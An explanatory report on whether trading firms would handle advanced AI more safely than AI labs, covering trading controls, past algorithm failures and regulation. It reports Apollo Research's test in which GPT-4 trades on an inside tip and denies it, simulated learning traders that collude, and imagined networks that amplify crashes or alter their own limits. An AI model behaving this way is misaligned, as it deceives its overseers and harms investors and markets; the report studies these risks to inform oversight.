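The 2020 discussion was about trading systems, but financial firms now also use general-purpose agents. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) describes several from a conference in New York that October. At Citadel Securities, agents read project reports, staff messages and code changes to find projects heading for trouble. In a test on old records, 18% of the apparently healthy projects that the system flagged got into difficulty within three months, compared with 10% of those it didn't flag. Bridgewater's agents suggest research questions, and its investors decide which to pursue.

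These are modest uses, and people make the final decisions. But a firm that led the world in general AI ability would have much better agents, and it would probably use them to improve its AI, not just to watch over projects. The researcher's point that a trading system can't transform the world wouldn't apply then, because the firm's most important system wouldn't be a trading system.

Agents also weaken the objection. A $500 million trading limit does not stop an agent from copying confidential files, emailing a customer or changing the program that enforces the limit. So the firm can no longer cap its losses just by limiting how much an agent can trade. And agents that write software make many small, visible mistakes, so their owners have a reason to check them long before any catastrophe.

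Jane Street has responded this way. Its programmers rely heavily on types, which are labels for kinds of data that a computer checks before it runs a program. Well-chosen types can completely rule out some errors, such as data races, in which two parts of a program interfere by using the same data at once. Ordinary tests only rule out the errors that somebody thought to test for. The firm found types especially useful once agents were writing code, which led to its interest in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program has some property whatever input it gets. Jane Street's job advertisement *Formal Methods Engineer* is for a new team that will help validate code written by agents.

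Antithesis' *Now more than ever* (2026), a summary of a talk by Ron Minsky, adds that Jane Street still has people review code and runs simulations that give the same result each time, so programmers can reproduce failures. Minsky wants AI to help staff understand more, not to replace them.

This is voluntary spending on the control of AI, and it counts against the strongest version of the objector's argument, in which research that ignores safety always looks like the better investment. But commercial pressure leads firms to fund the kinds of checking that prevent commercial trouble, and a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Jane Street could prove that a program never buys more than a million shares, but the proof would not show whether the agent that wrote the program had also sent a copy of the firm's data to somebody else.

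Two scenarios on Cold Takes, a blog about the long-term effects of AI, suggest that this may not be enough. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, developers test their systems and reach some level of safety because they couldn't sell them otherwise. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, the company takes only basic and obvious precautions, and the story ends with AI taking control. Neither scenario is a forecast, and the second deliberately leaves out further precautions to see what would happen without them. Still, a trading firm that used its model only internally wouldn't even have to satisfy customers, so it could stop at a lower level of safety than a lab could.

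The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI predicted in its *Trustworthy AI Assessment List* (2019), feedback on a European checklist, that trading systems would misbehave early rather than after a long quiet period, and so give other industries a warning. Finance has a great deal of data and large rewards for new strategies, and the legal definition of market manipulation is too complicated to convey easily to a machine. A system might learn to make trades that indirectly push up a share's price and then sell immediately. Each trade could look legal, and people at the firm might not notice the pattern.

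If they were right, there would be warning signs before the end, which the objector doubted. But a warning changes what a firm does only if it costs the firm money. In 2012, a faulty program lost Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, and every trading firm wants to avoid a loss like that. But manipulation is profitable until somebody catches it, so a firm that looked only at its profits would mistake the early signs of a misaligned system for success.

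### Controls on trading

Trading firms' existing safeguards are mostly checks on orders. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade association FIA, starts with four such checks.

A maximum order size rejects any single order that is too big, but it can't stop a program stuck in a loop from sending many smaller ones. If the maximum is 10,000 shares and the program sends a thousand orders for 5,000 each, every order passes, and the firm ends up with five million shares. A maximum intraday position catches this by adding up the orders. With a limit of 200,000 shares, it would stop the program after 40 orders. Price tolerance blocks orders far from the current price, such as an offer to buy at $150 when the share is trading at $100. With cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange withdraws the firm's waiting orders if the connection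 breaks, so that nobody can trade against prices the firm is unable to update.

Firms also check trades after they happen. PostTrade360 describes one method from the FIA paper, which compares the trading program's records with drop copies, which are separate reports of the firm's completed trades. If the two differ, the program may have an incorrect record of what the firm holds. Exchanges also have policies for handling trades made in error, which give some protection when all other controls have failed.

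Before any of this, the firm tests the software. FIA's (2019) guide to building automated trading systems covers testing, disaster recovery and change management (the procedures for approving and recording each change to a live system). Exchanges run their own conformance tests. A firm can also release a new strategy in stages, trading tiny amounts at first and raising the limits as results come in.

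FIA (2024) says the practices should keep markets safe "regardless of the technology used". This is nearly true for orders. A position limit works the same way whether a person, a linear regression or a superintelligence places the order, provided that the system can't alter the limit. Its great strength is that it works even when nobody understands the model, but it doesn't prevent harm that doesn't involve an order.

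Trading systems are hard to shut down safely. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI warned that stopping all trading at once may make a market disturbance worse. If a market maker has bought a million shares and is halfway through selling futures to protect itself against a fall in their price, switching off its program leaves it only partly protected and removes a buyer from a market that may badly need one. The researchers therefore proposed that a firm should be able to hand over trading to a person or to a simpler system known to be safe. To shut down a general-purpose agent, the firm would also have to be sure that it had found every running copy.

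### What AI labs do differently

A trading firm's controls guard against a system that does its job badly, but AI labs also worry about the harm a highly capable model could do. A model that is excellent at programming may be able to break into other people's computers, and it could do this for a criminal or, if it is misaligned, on its own initiative. So labs test for dangerous abilities, for example by having a model attack a practice network. A safety framework publicly states which abilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024.

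Labs also do alignment research. Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, points to the lab's published approach, which has a section on misalignment. He compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people. More capable workers get more done, but some of their work may look good only because the employer is bad at judging it. Trading firms have less of this problem in their main business, since a bad forecast soon loses money. There is no comparable test of whether a model is trustworthy, and a firm used to judging its work by trading results might not realise how much harder it is to judge alignment research.

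Outside evaluators give labs another check, though it can come late. In *All of Ofer's Comments + Replies*, on the AI Alignment Forum, Ofer asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic had let ARC Evals, a testing group, examine smaller versions of GPT-4 and Claude before the labs trained the full models. Hjalmar Wijk replied that the group was too new to have tested very early versions, but that evaluating models during training would be valuable. Testing during training matters even more for a trading firm, which may start using a model without a release date for evaluators to work towards.

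| Practice | Mainly used by | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders and positions | Trading firms | Huge trades made by mistake | Harm that involves no order |
| Simulation and staged release | Both | Failures that appear in tests or at low stakes | A system that behaves differently when the stakes rise |
| Shutdown switches | Trading firms | Losses that are still growing | Damage caused by stopping, and copies elsewhere |
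| Tests for dangerous abilities | AI labs | Unknowingly using a model that can do great harm | Abilities the testers fail to bring out |
| Alignment research | AI labs | A model with goals its developers don't want | Goals that nobody yet knows how to detect |
| Published safety frameworks | AI labs | Quietly lowering the standard | A developer that openly changes its promises |
| Outside evaluators | AI labs | Mistakes that suit the developer | Problems in models they see too late or not at all |

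At the New York conference, John Feminella of Two Sigma described what is probably the closest practice at a financial firm to the labs' concerns. When staff build an agent with the firm's approved tools, a register automatically records its owner, its purpose, and the tools and systems it can reach. Feminella, who said he was speaking for himself, argued that an agent that releases software needs closer scrutiny than one that summarises support requests. He also recommended restricting agents' access and checking their actions as they run. Robinson's account suggests that the firm would at least know whom to ask about an agent, although the register can't show whether the agent is trustworthy. An agent built without the approved tools might not appear in the register.

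Two Sigma's register, Jane Street's work on formal methods and the audited software that checks orders at Hudson River Trading are useful, but none of them is a safety framework. To have one, a firm would need to name the abilities that would worry it, say how it tests for them, and commit to acting if a model has them. It could do all this privately, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. A firm with only price models would have little to put in a framework. Having one will matter more if the AI research groups at Optiver and Hudson River Trading develop capable general-purpose models.

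### Would finance do better than the labs?

There is a reasonable case that a leading trading firm would have reason to invest in safety. Trading firms lose their own money on many of their mistakes the same day they make them. They are used to having people and programs independent of the trading strategy control its limits, whereas a software company can more easily treat safety as a feature to add later. They also don't plan to give their best models to a billion people, some of whom would use them to commit crimes.

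Financial firms seem cautious about giving AI autonomy. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports that nearly half of the firms in a survey have generative AI in production. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. This is only weak evidence about the technology, because the traders also think that clients value human relationships, and they would rather not be replaced. Banks are holding back in some technical areas too. According to a headline listed with WatersTechnology's *Tale of two halves*, experts think agents are five years away from calculating XVAs, which are adjustments to a derivative's price for costs such as the risk that the other side doesn't pay. The obstacles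 are validation and accountability.

But according to another headline there, few banks formally evaluate whether human checks on generative AI work. Some use tools to test them, and others rely on judgement. This is worrying because a reviewer who approves everything provides no control. The habit of independent checking evidently doesn't carry over to new systems automatically. Proprietary trading firms may do better or worse than banks.

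Keeping a model inside the firm prevents misuse by the public, but it does much less to address misalignment. Ofer asked Shah how likely it was that an existential catastrophe from AI, if one happened, would come only after deployment, and Shah guessed 95%. He considered a system deployed once people were using it mainly for its outputs, so a trading firm's model would count as deployed when the firm's own staff started to rely on it. He expected a model to receive more than 99% of its inputs after deployment, with less monitoring than during training. A trading firm might monitor its models more closely than that, but it has the most practice in monitoring trades, and a misaligned agent could do damage without making any.

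One reason to think finance would do worse than AI labs on safety is that a proprietary trading firm exists to make money for its owners. AI labs want money too, which makes some people doubt their commitment to safety, but they have told the public, their staff and their investors that they care about it, and those people can hold them to it. A trading firm has made no such promise and, with no public users, has no reputation for safety to protect. If an agent nearly caused a disaster, the firm would have a strong incentive to fix the fault quietly, and other developers wouldn't learn from it.

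Robinson thinks trading firms now talk more openly about their AI because they have to compete with the labs for researchers. Researchers who care about safety could refuse to join a firm that hasn't published a safety framework, and if enough did, the firm would have a commercial reason to publish one. The firm could also use the labs' published alignment research for free. But if it were ahead of the labs, its models might have problems the labs hadn't encountered yet, and its own staff would have to study them.

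A leading trading firm would probably be better than a lab at stopping its systems from losing money, but worse at finding out whether a general-purpose model was dangerous. If the firm had only a very good trading model, it might well do better overall. For a model that could do AI research or break into computers, the labs' practices matter more, and the firm would have a weaker incentive to adopt them.

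The Berkeley researchers made one suggestion that would change firms' incentives. They proposed asking firms whether they had considered insurance, since a crash caused by AI could cost far more than most companies can pay. Suppose a firm's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing a market crash that costs other people $50 billion. If the firm had to insure itself for the full amount, it would pay at least $500 million a year. A $100 million safety project that halved the risk would then save the firm $250 million a year in premiums, so it would want to do the project for the money alone. Insurance can't create the same incentive to prevent human extinction, because no insurer could pay and nobody would be left to make a claim.

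## How trading algorithms have failed and what AI traders do in experiments

In the two best-documented failures of automated trading, the programs followed rules that people had written and did not learn. The failures still matter for AI because both times the programs did enormous damage before anybody understood what was happening, and a learning system is harder to understand than those programs were.

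### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within an hour. Regulators traced the fall to one investor that wanted protection against losses on its shares. The investor set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts the sale at $4.1 billion.

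WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor used an algorithm that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold all the contracts within 20 minutes. A trader could instead have sold them by hand, or in one block to a single buyer.

Volume is usually a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, but here it was inflated by high-frequency traders, who bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, and the algorithm sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next. If high-frequency traders pass those 1,800 around five times, they add 9,000 to the volume, and the algorithm sells another 810 even though no new buyer has appeared.

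As prices fell, many market makers switched off their programs to protect themselves. The official report, excerpted in *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010), warns that a liquidity crisis can develop when many firms withdraw at once. With few real offers left, some shares traded at stub quotes. These are absurd prices, such as one cent or $100,000, that market makers posted only because they always had to quote both a buying and a selling price. The futures began to recover after the exchange's software halted trading in them for five seconds, which gave people and programs time to reassess.

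The sale may not have been the only cause. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large fake orders, a practice called spoofing, in the same contracts that day. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but people still disagree about how much he contributed.

Most of the programs involved worked as their owners intended. The selling algorithm followed its instructions exactly, and a market maker that withdraws from a falling market is being prudent. So each firm could have tested its own software thoroughly and found nothing wrong. A maximum order size wouldn't have helped either, because the investor meant to sell 75,000 contracts and the algorithm sent them in small pieces. A price limit would have helped, because it would have made the algorithm slow down or stop as the market fell.

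### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker and market maker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the details.

Knight's SMARS system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using a SMARS feature named Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop sending orders.

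In July 2012 Knight added code for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The eighth server then received customers' orders with the flag set and ran the old code. From 212 orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second.

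Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so the servers began to malfunction in the same way.

By the time it stopped, Knight owned $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had bet $3.15 billion against 74 others. Other investors suffered too. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

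The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate that morning, they would have passed the limit in about a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to SMARS, so exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Staff were supposed to catch breaches by watching a screen, but it didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight had released the code in stages over several days, normally a good precaution. It didn't help because the fault had no effect until real orders arrived with the flag set. A general-purpose agent could also pass a staged release if it behaved badly only in a situation that hadn't come up yet.

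Knight is also evidence against relying on a trading firm's self-interest. The firm stood to lose its own money immediately, and a second technician could have prevented the disaster in a few minutes. It had even had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with the firm, less than a thirtieth of what the accident cost it. The prospect of losing $460 million didn't make Knight careful, so a somewhat larger fine probably wouldn't have either.

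### Learning traders that stop competing

A program that learns can also cause harm that nobody wrote into its rules. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earned the most. The traders learned to make more money than they would have by competing, even though they did not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

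In each round of the basic version, two traders know exactly what a new asset will be worth when the round ends. The more they buy, the more the price rises. Random orders also move the price, and a third group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price based on the combined orders, but can't tell the informed ones from the random ones.

The traders can make more money by cooperating, but cooperation is difficult because each can then gain at the other's expense. Suppose an asset is worth $1.20 more than usual, and every share the two traders buy raises its price by a tenth of a cent. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises by 80 cents, so they make 40 cents a share, or $160 each. Neither can do better by changing only their own order, so this is the competitive outcome. If each buys 300, the price rises by 60 cents and each makes $180, the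 most they can make together. But then either trader could buy 450 instead and make $202.50, leaving the other with $135.

Each simulated trader uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's value. After each round it updates one estimate:

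new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

At first it mostly places random orders, and over time it increasingly chooses the order with the highest estimate.

When there was little random trading, the programs' profits were about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. In the example, that would be $175 each. The researchers report profits about 10% above the competitive level, when a perfect cartel of two would make only 12.5% more. By the same arithmetic, a perfect cartel of nine would make almost 2.8 times the competitive profit. But from four traders upwards, larger groups cooperated less successfully, capturing a smaller share of the possible gain.

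A kind of punishment kept the programs trading cautiously. As long as the last price suggested that both had traded cautiously, both continued to do so. When the researchers moved the price slightly, the programs didn't change how they traded. After a larger move, both traded aggressively in the next round, and less so in the one after, before returning to caution. They reacted the same way when the researchers forced one of them to place a bigger order. That program gained for one round, and then both lost. When the researchers stopped giving the programs the last price, the extra profit disappeared.

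With a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little for punishment to work, but the programs still made extra profit because of a flaw in how they learned. Large orders sometimes lost heavily by chance. A program then gave such orders a very low estimated value and stopped placing them, so the estimate was never corrected. Good luck had no lasting effect, because the program kept repeating the orders with the highest estimates until those estimates came back down. Both programs therefore ended up trading too cautiously, which raised both their profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence".

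Either way, the market became less liquid and its prices less accurate. In one simulation with little random trading, almost all of the traders' profit came from the investors who ignored news. A regulator would have trouble preventing both kinds of behaviour with one rule. Limiting the programs' memory, for example, makes them less able to punish each other but may make them more likely to reject good strategies too early.

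### How realistic the simulations are

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs have no agreement. That is a fair point about the word, but an investor who gets a worse price loses the same amount whatever anyone calls it. The Wharton researchers define collusion by how the traders behave because the programs have no intentions to examine.

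A bigger problem is that no market stays the same for as long as the programs need to settle down. They took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second of American trading hours, that is between about three and a half years and 8,500 years.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets first, where billions of rounds take only hours. Newer methods also learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes work in which programs that set shop prices reached prices above the competitive level much sooner than Q-learning does. But a firm's simulator relies on the firm's guess about how rivals behave. A program that learned to cooperate with simulated rivals might lose business to the real ones, which trained elsewhere.

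The two mechanisms also differ in how well they would hold up against a clever competitor. Under the punishment mechanism, a firm that trades more aggressively soon loses profit as a result. In the noisy market, when the researchers forced one program to place a larger order, it made more money and the other program didn't react. A human analyst who used a formula to find the best order could therefore take the extra profit every round, and the arrangement would collapse. That makes artificial stupidity less of a threat in markets where at least one firm has competent staff, even though simple programs fall into it more easily.

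Most trading models only predict prices, though, so they don't learn how rivals react to their own trades. The simulations apply to programs that learn how to place orders, such as Nasdaq's SEC-approved order type that uses reinforcement learning. The researchers call their work a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that learning programs can stop competing without being instructed to, but not that any have done so in a real market.

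### A language model and an inside tip

At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, the safety organisation Apollo Research demonstrated a different kind of misbehaviour by GPT-4, which it had put in charge of trading for an imaginary investment company. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* describes what happened.

Imaginary employees told the model that the company was struggling and needed good results. They also gave it confidential news of a coming merger that would raise another company's share price, and told it that trading on such news is illegal. The model acknowledged that it shouldn't use the tip. After another message about the company's troubles, it judged that doing nothing was riskier than breaking the rule, and it bought the shares. When someone asked, it denied using inside information.

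GPT-4 did this consistently in repeated tests. But Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said his team had to look for a scenario in which it would, and that models wouldn't act this way in most situations. He called the behaviour "more of an accident" than a plot. He was more worried about later models, which might not be far from meaningful deception.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that people have read too much into the experiment. The prompt cast the model as an investment manager under pressure, and the model may simply have continued the story plausibly. The wording of its instructions also greatly changed how often it made the illegal trade. On this view, the experiment shows that GPT-4 could write the part of a dishonest trader, but not that it had formed a goal to deceive.

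If a trading firm connects the model to a real account, the trade is illegal and the report to the manager is false, whether or not the model is playing a part. But this distinction affects how the firm can prevent the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on the wording of the prompt, the firm can reduce it with better instructions. If it comes from a stable goal of the model's own, the model might follow those instructions only when it predicts that somebody will check.

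GPT-4 is long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of this scenario with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is *ReguSim* (2026), a simulated market in which software checks each of a language model's orders against fixed trading rules. It tests whether a model follows the rules it can state, since a model may correctly mention a restriction on selling certain shares and then sell them. Some models had few orders rejected partly because they hardly traded. GPT-5.1 looked good in *AStockArena* for a similar reason.

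*ReguSim* also includes a separate test in which models look for other traders' violations. The best language model did worse than a smaller system trained specifically for the job and given the same evidence. So a firm that used one language model to check another's trades would probably have a weaker safeguard than if it used a specialized system.

Neither part of *ReguSim* puts the model under pressure to break a rule and then asks it for an honest account, so the test can't show whether newer models would do what GPT-4 did.

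### Hall's two imagined traders

In a May 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, tried to work out the several steps between these experiments and an actual disaster. He imagined two neural networks that choose and carry out their own trades. He stressed that he was describing future risks and hadn't seen them in the market.

Hall called one of them Val. It estimates what assets are really worth, buys those that are too cheap and sells those that are too expensive. Because Val can take in far more data than people, it outperforms them, and investors move their money to it. Human traders leave the business. Hall saw this happen early in his career, when traders like him competed to react first to new employment figures. Computers are now so much faster that it makes no sense for people to try.

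For a long time Val makes prices more accurate. But once the market is full of traders like it, few others are left to disagree with them. Val may also fail in odd ways, which Hall compares to the failures of image-recognition networks. Researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for a human to see, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. A tiny change in prices might similarly turn Val's "buy" into "strong sell", and its manager would struggle to tell whether that was an error or a discovery.

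Borrowing makes a mistake like this more dangerous. As more money follows the same strategy, each trade earns less, so funds borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. It almost collapsed in 1998 after a financial crisis in Russia, and the Federal Reserve had to organise a rescue.

The other network, Flo, trades on predictions of what other traders are about to do, not on what an asset is worth. If Flo predicts that a fund will have to sell a million shares, it sells first and buys back after the price has fallen, even if the shares were already cheap. Val loses money when markets are suddenly disrupted, but Flo may profit. Hall fears that Flo could learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and begin to make shocks worse for that reason, though nobody would notice anything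 wrong on a normal day. He also expects networks like Flo to learn to cooperate with one another, citing an earlier version of the work by Dou and colleagues.

Val is more plausible than Flo because large networks that forecast prices already exist. Hall's description of the industry is outdated on this point. He cited a Dutch survey in which proprietary traders mostly used linear and logistic regression, but a year later Hudson River Trading said that large models had completely replaced its older methods. To become Flo, a network would also need to learn from the effects of its own trades, and severe shocks are rare, so it would have few real examples to learn from. A firm could generate more in a simulator, but much would then depend on whether the simulator rewarded the network for profits it made by causing a crash.

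Hall proposes that firms train such systems extensively, test them in simulated markets alongside other learning systems, and run them with strict loss limits, constant monitoring and a kill switch. Managers should remain responsible for whatever the system does. If a firm chooses a complex model over a simple one, it can't excuse a failure by saying that the model behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it. In a safer approach that Hall says some firms already use, deep learning finds new trading signals and a simpler, more predictable program trades on them.

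He also proposes that firms train their systems to follow the financial rulebook, much as Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution. Firms would have to repeat the training so that the system didn't forget it, and test whether the system valued compliance or only avoided getting caught. Apollo's experiment shows why that test is necessary, since GPT-4 could state the rule just before breaking it. *ReguSim* gives a reason to keep separate software that checks every order, however well the system is trained.

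Finally, Hall wants a new kind of stress test. Banks already calculate whether they would survive a crash. Hall would also search for unusual conditions that make a trading system behave erratically and for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks. Firms would have to repeat these tests, because a system that keeps learning may change after it passes.

### Whether traders on the same models act alike

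Hall suspects that AI will make traders behave more alike over the medium term. He concedes that it could do the opposite, at least at first, if firms give their networks different data and train them to trade over different periods. The worry about similar behavior is more serious with language models, because thousands of investors can rent the same one.

A market can set sensible prices even if most of its traders are foolish, as long as their mistakes are independent and roughly cancel. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this fails when traders use the same model and make the same mistakes. Sury worries about dozens of funds using the same two or three language models to read the same company reports. He cites research by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, who found that trading agents with similar designs react to the same signals in similar ways.

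There is some direct evidence that language models agree too much. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a study in which ten language models making forecasts in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, ten of them are worth

10 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones, so a value of 1.4 implies a correlation of about 0.68. In another study they cite, the more capable models were also the more alike.

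The results of their own experiment were more mixed. They told each of three models that it held 300 shares of a company and showed it recent prices, sometimes with a false, unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. All three models usually sold, and when they did, they sold all or nearly all their shares.

Without the headline, the models behaved very differently from one another. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna never traded on price movements alone. Google's gemini-3.5-flash often bought after a fall. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the model was already losing money.

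The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that traded as the models had. The table shows how far the price fell with 400 agents, all based on the same model. Without any agents, the price fell by 0.1% after the headline and by 9.2% in a crash with an outside cause, which was about as large as the 2010 crash.

| | gpt-5.6-luna | deepseek-v4-flash | gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
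| Share of cases in which the model sold after the headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fall in price after the headline | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Fall in price in the outside crash | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

So using a variety of models would help in a crash that begins with falling prices, because only some of them make it worse. It would help much less against alarming news, because most models respond to it in the same way. But when the researchers showed the models a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, the DeepSeek and Google models nearly always sold, while OpenAI's nearly always held, usually because the report was unconfirmed.

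The simulated share is thinly traded. The 400 agents together own about $12 million of it, and selling that much over ten minutes would lower the price by 2.6%. For a share that is a hundred times easier to trade, the same crash would take roughly 40,000 agents, all holding that share and reacting within a few minutes of one another. Robinhood, an American broker for small investors, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, but their owners presumably hold many different shares and use different models. Such a crash therefore looks possible today in a small company's shares but unlikely in Microsoft's.

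The record of professional funds is more reassuring. The returns of AI-driven hedge funds had a lower average correlation than those of similar funds, although luck could explain part of the difference. Large funds tend to keep people in charge of decisions, and they adapt the models in different ways. At D. E. Shaw, for instance, each trading desk can build its own tools, according to Sury. Firms like Hudson River Trading and Jane Street train their own trading models on private data, so they don't share a supplier's mistakes. Their models may still make some of the same mistakes, because the firms buy the same exchange data and hire from the same small group of researchers.

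Investors can also crowd into the same trades without language models. Sury mentions the summer of 2025, when funds that bet on some shares and against others lost about 4% in under two months while the market rose 8%. He presents this as a slower version of what language models might do. It could equally suggest that ordinary quantitative methods had already made funds behave alike, so language models would add less to the problem than he fears.

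Wang and Saxena also tested safeguards like the ones Hall recommends. Software that froze all the agents' orders after a sharp fall, without waiting for a language model to respond, reduced the fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1% and stopped the agents from deepening the outside crash. The trading pauses that American exchanges adopted after 2010 didn't start in any of the headline runs with 200 or 400 agents.

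The effect of a loss limit depended on its design. A limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss kept it from making the outside crash worse. A stop-loss, which automatically sells the shares after the same loss, made the crash worse, though it would have looked like a sensible precaution to the investor who set it. The first sales lowered the price and triggered more stop-losses, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

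## Which rules would reach a trading firm with an advanced model

Regulators already require some of the safeguards that worked in those simulations, such as limits on orders. But they might still know nothing about a general-purpose model inside a trading firm, and an invented case helps show why.

Suppose a proprietary trading firm based in New York had $2 billion in revenue last year. It trains a general-purpose model with 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take Jane Street's Texas site about 290 days. Only the firm's staff use the model, which writes software, reads company reports and suggests trading strategies. The firm doesn't sell access to the model or tell anyone outside that it exists.

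### Rules about orders

In the United States, the main rule on automated trading is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted six months after the flash crash. It applies to any broker that can send orders straight to an exchange. Before sending an order, the broker's software must check that the order wouldn't exceed a preset capital or credit limit, and that its price and size aren't obviously wrong. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital.

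This rule would apply to the hypothetical firm. A firm that trades directly on an American stock exchange normally has to register as a broker, even if it has no customers. If it sends orders through a broker instead, that broker has to run the checks.

The SEC's inspectors would examine the firm's orders and the controls on them, not the general-purpose model. If the model wrote a new trading program, the program's orders would have to pass the usual checks, but the firm wouldn't have to tell the SEC what had written the program. The requirement that the broker keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control" could matter more as agents improve, because a firm that let an agent edit its own limits would arguably be breaking the rule.

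FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, also requires the people mainly responsible for designing a stock-trading algorithm to register and pass an exam. A model can't register, so a firm that used one to design an algorithm would still have to name a person responsible for it.

European regulators can examine how the firm trades more closely. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, a firm that trades by algorithm has to notify its national regulator and the exchange. It must test its algorithms, monitor them in real time, assess its systems every year and be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. The regulator can demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests. Some firms that trade only with their own money don't need a licence, but high-frequency traders do. If the invented firm does high-frequency trading from an office in Amsterdam,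 these rules apply to that office. Britain kept most of them when it left the EU.

MiFID II counts trading as algorithmic only if a program decides details of the order, such as its price or timing, with little or no human involvement. Using a model to suggest a strategy to a trader doesn't meet that definition, however capable the model is. The regulator might learn about the model if the firm let it place orders or mentioned it when describing a strategy.

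American hedge funds generally file disclosures as investment advisers, and Chen and colleagues used these to count the advisers that mention AI. A proprietary trading firm normally doesn't file them because it doesn't manage anyone else's money.

### Guidance on banks' models

Bank supervisors examine models much more directly. In April 2026 the three main American bank regulators replaced the guidance they had used since 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes how a bank should check any model that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The bank should normally validate a model before using it, compare its outputs with what happened and keep a list of its models. It should also consider whether several models could fail together because they depend on the same data. The people who challenge a model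 need the expertise to find its faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed.

A trading firm with a similar system would be better protected against bad forecasts. But the guidance is for banking organisations, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets, so it doesn't cover the invented firm. Even banks don't strictly have to follow it. The Federal Reserve writes that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

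The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. It therefore covers a price-forecasting network at JPMorgan but not the language models the bank's staff use. So the guidance would not cover the invented firm's model even if the firm were a bank. The regulators may fill this gap, since they plan to ask for information about AI models of both kinds, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026).

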